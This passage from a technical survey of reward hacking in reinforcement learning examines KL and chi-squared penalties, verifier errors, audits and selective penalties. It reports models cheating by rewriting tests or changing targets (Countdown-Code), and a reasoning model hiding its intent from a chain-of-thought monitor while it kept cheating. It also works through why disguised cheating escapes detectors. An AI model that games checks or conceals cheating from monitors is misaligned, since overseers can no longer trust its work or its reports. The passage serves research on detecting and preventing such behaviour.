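4. Replace each proxy reward with $\hat R-\dfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,(e^{\hat d}-1)$.
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the new rewards.

Suppose a state-action pair accounts for 2% of the new policy's time and 0.5% of the reference's. The ratio is 4, so $\hat d=1.39$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and an estimated divergence of 0.25, the program subtracts $0.2\times 3=0.6$ points from the reward for that pair.

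Because the penalty uses an exponential, a small error in $\hat d$ can cause a huge error in the reward. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the subtracted term and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate the divergence. These changes weaken the method at extreme ratios, where it was supposed to be strongest. Once the subtracted term has a maximum, an exploit whose reward exceeds that maximum can be worth using whatever its ratio.

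### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators and three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In a small grid world, a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The third environment is a language model task that uses a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true objective.

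The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
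| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did no better than the reference. Penalties on states and actions together recovered most of the possible improvement, with little difference between KL and chi-squared. Chi-squared mattered much more in the tomato world. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24. So the evidence for measuring visited states is stronger than the evidence for replacing KL with chi-squared.

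For the language model, the two divergences differ by only 0.13 points, but results varied more across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference's. All five chi-squared models won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL models won up to 53.8%, but one won only 11.9%, a clear case of reward hacking. With five runs per divergence, these results are suggestive at best.

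The reference policies were also fairly good. In the glucose task, the reference imitated a controller tuned by its designers. In the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random. The experiments therefore don't show how much a policy could improve on a poor reference under a chi-squared penalty.

The coefficients are a further reason for caution. With chi-squared on states and actions, the best traffic result came at a coefficient of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation, which the theorem supports only if $r$ is at least 0.98. At half that coefficient, the median was still good, but scores varied enormously between runs. At a quarter of it, the median fell to −54.35. In the pandemic task, the best coefficient was 0.02 times the standard deviation, which would require $r$ to be at least 0.9998. Halving it lowered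 the score from −11.17 to −27.16, far below the reference. A designer who couldn't see the true reward would have had no obvious way to tell that the best setting was so close to one that failed.

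## Errors that distance from the reference cannot reveal

Even with the right coefficient, a penalty measures only how far a policy has moved from the reference, not whether the move was an improvement.

Suppose a model writes programs and an automatic test accepts or rejects them. The table compares the reference with two trained policies. Each policy leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

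| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Proxy score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.117 | 0.233 |
| Policy B | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.117 | 0.233 |

Policy A replaces rejected programs with correct ones, while policy B replaces them with faulty ones that pass the test. Their penalised scores are equal for every penalty coefficient, so the objective gives no reason to prefer A.

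### When wrong answers gain share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training of this kind. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier gives 1 point to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every answer is either correct, wrongly accepted (which they call a hack) or rightly rejected.

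Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of a hack. The average proxy reward is the acceptance rate, $p=p_G+p_H$, and the average true reward is $p_G$. The share of hacks among accepted answers is $q=p_H/p$.

For each group of answers, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. It points in the direction in which a small change in the weights raises that probability fastest. With subscripts $G$, $H$ and $N$ for correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, training on the verifier's reward raises $q$ exactly when

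$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\;>\;0.$$

The first term can have either sign, and is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative. Hacks earn reward too, so they influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem where they could calculate every probability. In three versions, the acceptance rate started at two thirds and hacks made up 30% of accepted answers. These versions differed only in the features of the rejected answers.

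| First term at the start | Second term at the start | Sum | Correct answers as acceptance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rise briefly, then fall |
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rise for longer, then fall |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Keep rising |

A designer who knew the verifier's error rate on the starting policy's answers still couldn't have predicted which of these would happen.

Correct answers can become more common even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the share of hacks rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers rise from 45% to 64% of all answers. If acceptance then reaches 90% and the share of hacks reaches 40%, correct answers fall to 54%, even though the verifier's reward has kept rising.

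### Swapping the labels

Moya and colleagues prove that nothing computed from the policy and the verifier alone, whether a better penalty or a closer analysis of the training logs, is guaranteed to reveal which accepted answers are wrong.

Suppose programs of types A and B both pass every test. In one possible world, A is correct and B is faulty. In another, B is correct and A is faulty. The argument then goes as follows:

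1. The verifier accepts both types in both worlds, so training produces the same record of prompts, answers, rewards, gradients and weights.
2. A method that uses only this record makes the same updates in both worlds.
3. In the first world, success means making B rarer without making A rarer. In the second, it means making A rarer without making B rarer.
4. No single sequence of updates can do both, so any such method fails in at least one of the worlds.

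Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the same verifier checks them all. Random choices don't help either, since they contain no information about which world is real. The argument covers both a KL penalty with a fixed reference and gradient regularisation, which uses only the slope of the proxy reward.

This is a worst-case result. A method may still work on a particular task, and the argument fails if any fact rules out one of the two worlds. For example, a programmer can rule out the second world by reading a single type B program and finding the bug.

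The proof also uses the same reference policy in both worlds, although a designer normally has some reason to trust the reference. If the reference writes type A programs far more often than type B, and people have found its work mostly reliable, then A is probably the correct type. A KL penalty uses this information by making it harder for B to overtake A. Much of the practical case for the penalty therefore depends on the reference favouring correct answers over hacks, and the verifier can't check whether it does.

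### How much hacking a small divergence permits

The KL penalty does still limit the total probability of hacks. If training starts at the reference and never lowers the penalised objective, the earlier bound on the divergence, $B/\lambda$, becomes $(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})/\lambda$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's acceptance rate. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\lvert p_H-p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}\rvert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

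Sorting answers into hacks and non-hacks gives a tighter limit. The KL divergence between the resulting two-category distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of the reference's answers, and 1% of the reference's answers are hacks.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Largest KL, in nats | Hacks at most, by Pinsker | Hacks at most, tighter limit |
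|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 46% | 19% |
| 0.04 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

The common penalty coefficient of 0.04 does not guarantee that a policy will avoid hacking the proxy. If 1% of the reference's outputs are hacks, a policy that produces only those hacks, in their original proportions, has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, and so a penalty of only about 0.18.

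The limit is also relative to the reference. If 30% of the reference's answers are hacks, a model with zero divergence from it also produces 30% hacks. A penalty can even undo an improvement. Moya and colleagues describe a model that chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one when the verifier accepts both. Both answers earn the same reward, so only the penalty affects training. If the model has come to favour the correct answer more strongly than the reference does, a penalty on changes in the two answers' relative probability moves the model back towards the wrong answer.

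### When the reference is at fault

Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among answers with the same proxy reward, and here all accepted answers have the same reward. So if a quarter of the reference's accepted answers to a prompt are hacks, a quarter of the best policy's will be too, whatever the penalty coefficient.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether inheriting this share is good or bad. They used 64 multiplication problems and a language model with about 100,000 weights. Only 100 answers were possible, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one.

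Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer 44% of the time, and hacks made up an average of 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty cut this share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to about 97%, even though the verifier rewarded hacks throughout.

This happened because all the problems shared the same weights. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on one problem is rejected on the other 63, and each rejection lowers its probability on all of them. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving every problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems on which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer no longer had an effect.

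A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 removed this benefit. The average share of hacks stayed at its starting level instead of falling by about 10 percentage points, and accuracy dropped from 0.978 to 0.821.

Inherited hacks explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Applying the formula for the best policy to the probabilities in the model's original training targets gives about 82% correct answers, which matches the result, along with about 11% hacks and 7% answers the verifier rejects. A good part of the lost accuracy is therefore the ordinary effect of a strong penalty.

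The beneficial suppression isn't reliable either. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, training on the other problems no longer suppressed it. At one learning rate, the share of hacks then rose by 60 percentage points, and a penalty strong enough to keep the reference's share would have helped a great deal. At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

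The experiment is very small, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in the model's earlier training. But it shows that staying close to the reference can preserve an error that ordinary training would have reduced.

### References that learn from examples

Many references learn by imitation, which creates another source of error. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that such a reference may give unwanted behaviour enough probability for a KL penalty to permit it.

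Suppose a model imitates a trusted office worker who would never forge a document. Its training examples don't show what the worker would do in an unfamiliar situation, so the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the worker carrying out a long forgery. Every sequence of actions in the forgery is then at least a thousandth as likely under the imitator as under a policy that always forges. The KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is therefore at most $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, over the entire task.

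The forgery's divergence from the imitator is about 7 nats, only one more than that of best-of-1,000 sampling. If the forgery takes 1,000 steps, this averages 0.007 nats per step. Its divergence from the real worker, who would never commit it, would be infinite. The penalty can't correct for this difference because it is calculated from the imitator's probabilities. Training still has to find the forgery, and the gain in proxy reward has to exceed the penalty.

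Bad examples can also enter the training data directly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass without solving the puzzle by rewriting the test to accept any answer or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

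OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. Following common practice, Khalifa and colleagues kept those that passed the test. In about 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained, the model had cheated. The filter couldn't remove these solutions because it relied on the same proxy that the model had exploited.

When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but when it was trained on the examples first, it cheated on 96% of puzzles after reinforcement learning. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on the same examples.

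A KL penalty would give little protection if the reference reproduced the 1.2% rate. Always cheating would then have a divergence of at most 4.4 nats, so a coefficient of 0.04 would subtract at most 0.18 points. On a puzzle the model can't solve, cheating would raise the reward from 0 to 1 before the penalty.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

If the missing information is which accepted answers are wrong, the obvious remedy is to check some of them. Moya and colleagues call this an audit. They use the results to estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction in which the probability of hacks rises fastest, and subtract a multiple of that estimate from each training step.

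Subtracting this direction can also make correct answers rarer, because both kinds of answer depend on the same weights. Their remedy, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the direction that would change the acceptance rate:

$$v=\nabla p_H-\frac{\nabla p\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}\,\nabla p.$$

Subtracting a small multiple of $v$ leaves acceptance unchanged to a first approximation, so any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

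Suppose a model has two weights, with $\nabla p_H=(1,0)$ and $\nabla p_G=(0.5,1)$. For each unit of correction, subtracting $\nabla p_H$ lowers the probability of hacks by 1 and that of correct answers by 0.5. Subtracting $v$ instead lowers the probability of hacks by 0.31 and raises that of correct answers by 0.31. But the ordinary training step raises the probability of hacks by 1.5, so subtracting $v$ needs a strength of at least 4.9 to make hacks rarer overall.

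The theorem assumes that audits cover all the hacks the policy might produce. To test the method with fewer audits, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. No run used a KL penalty.

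| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No correction | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers cut the average number of audits per run from about 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The projection made little difference to the final result, but it helped early on. When every accepted answer was audited, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

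These numbers are encouraging partly because more than half of the starting model's accepted answers were hacks, so even a few audits found many. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were a hack, 72 random audits would find no hacks 93% of the time. The labels were also exact and free, because a program could calculate the right answer. A verifier that used that program would have had no errors to correct. In a realistic task, each audit might take an expert an hour.

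The value of limited checking depends on which errors it finds. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus another wrong answer that varied by problem. One repair removed the shared error and the other removed all the individual ones, so both removed the same number of mistaken acceptances. At the learning rate given by their selection rule, accuracy reached 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At a higher rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so comparing rewards would not have identified the better repair.

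### Penalising cheating or removing its examples

In the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tried reducing the reward for cheating. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned 0, and a detected cheat earned $1-P$, with $P$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

Even the largest of these penalties leaves cheating with a higher reward than failing, so all three settings still favour cheating on a puzzle the model can never solve. If the model solves a puzzle honestly with probability $h$, honesty gets a higher reward on average only when $h$ is greater than $1-P$. This means a success rate above 75% when $P=0.25$ and above 25% when $P=0.75$.

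Nevertheless, every setting reduced cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's true reward kept improving during training. On two other programming benchmarks, increasing the penalty also reduced the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

The alternative was to delete the cheating examples before the first stage of training and leave the reinforcement learning unchanged. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method tested. Instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating, but they did much worse on the true reward, and the stricter version drove it to zero.

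Filtering requires a reliable check of every example, but only once, whereas a penalty requires a detector that runs on every answer during training. In this puzzle detection is easy, because a wrong answer can pass only if the model has changed a file, and a program can compare the files before and after the model answers. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a one-off check is feasible and a penalty otherwise.

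That advice fits their main experiment, but filtering only prevents what a model would learn from the examples. It would not have helped with the two models that learned to cheat without seeing any. A developer who can't rule out such discoveries has good reason to use both.

### Penalising only the doubtful scores

A designer who cannot identify a proxy's errors may still have some idea of where the proxy is unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such information to apply the KL penalty selectively when training image-generation models. It compares the proxy's score for each image with the scores from two other reward models.

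Each image's uncertainty score is the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share that it beats on the two other models. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other models scores $0.95-0.25=0.70$. The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest scores. The other two models are small, so the extra computation is negligible.

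He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxies. One measured whether the text in an image was legible and correct, and the other measured whether the image had the right objects, colours and positions. The table also includes scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used to train the model or select images.

| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
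|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective KL | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Selective KL and diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty kept nearly all of the proxy gain and avoided much of the decline in HPSv3, but the ordinary penalty gave better HPSv3 scores on both tasks. On the objects task, every selective version ended with a lower HPSv3 score than the starting model. Selectivity made training faster but did not fully prevent over-optimisation.

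The selective versions also reset the reference periodically and used a coefficient of 0.04, against 0.01 for the ordinary penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting which images to penalise. He and colleagues report good results on other quality measures, but two of these come from the same models used for that selection, so those two are weaker evidence.

The method fails if the other models share the proxy's mistake. If all three overrate oversaturated colours, an oversaturated image gets a low uncertainty score and no penalty. The method can also make the opposite error, penalising an image with excellent lettering and an ordinary background only because the other models don't reward lettering.

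### When the detector becomes a target

Once a detector affects the reward, training favours answers that escape it, just as an agent can lower a side-effect penalty without avoiding the side effect. Suppose a cheat earns 1 point but loses 0.75 if detected, and the detector catches 90% of crude cheats but only 10% of disguised ones. Crude cheating then earns 0.325 points on average and disguised cheating earns 0.925. The penalty discourages cheating in general, but it also gives disguised cheating a 0.6-point advantage over crude cheating that did not exist before.

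Khalifa and colleagues cite an example from Baker and colleagues (2025). A reasoning model first learned to cheat openly on programming tasks, for example by rewriting the grading scripts. Under stronger optimisation, it learned to hide its intent when writing out its reasoning and kept cheating at a high rate.

Cheating in the number puzzle is hard to hide from the file comparison, but most tasks have no such simple test. On the other programming benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to judge whether a solution cheated. It agreed with human annotators on between 75% and 97% of solutions, depending on the model and the benchmark. That may be accurate enough to measure cheating in a finished model. But if the same judge set the reward, training could exploit its mistakes, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the model's answers.

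Random audits are harder to evade if they test whether a program works, because disguising a faulty program doesn't fix it. If the auditor only reads the program and decides whether it looks right, a well-disguised faulty program can pass the audit too.
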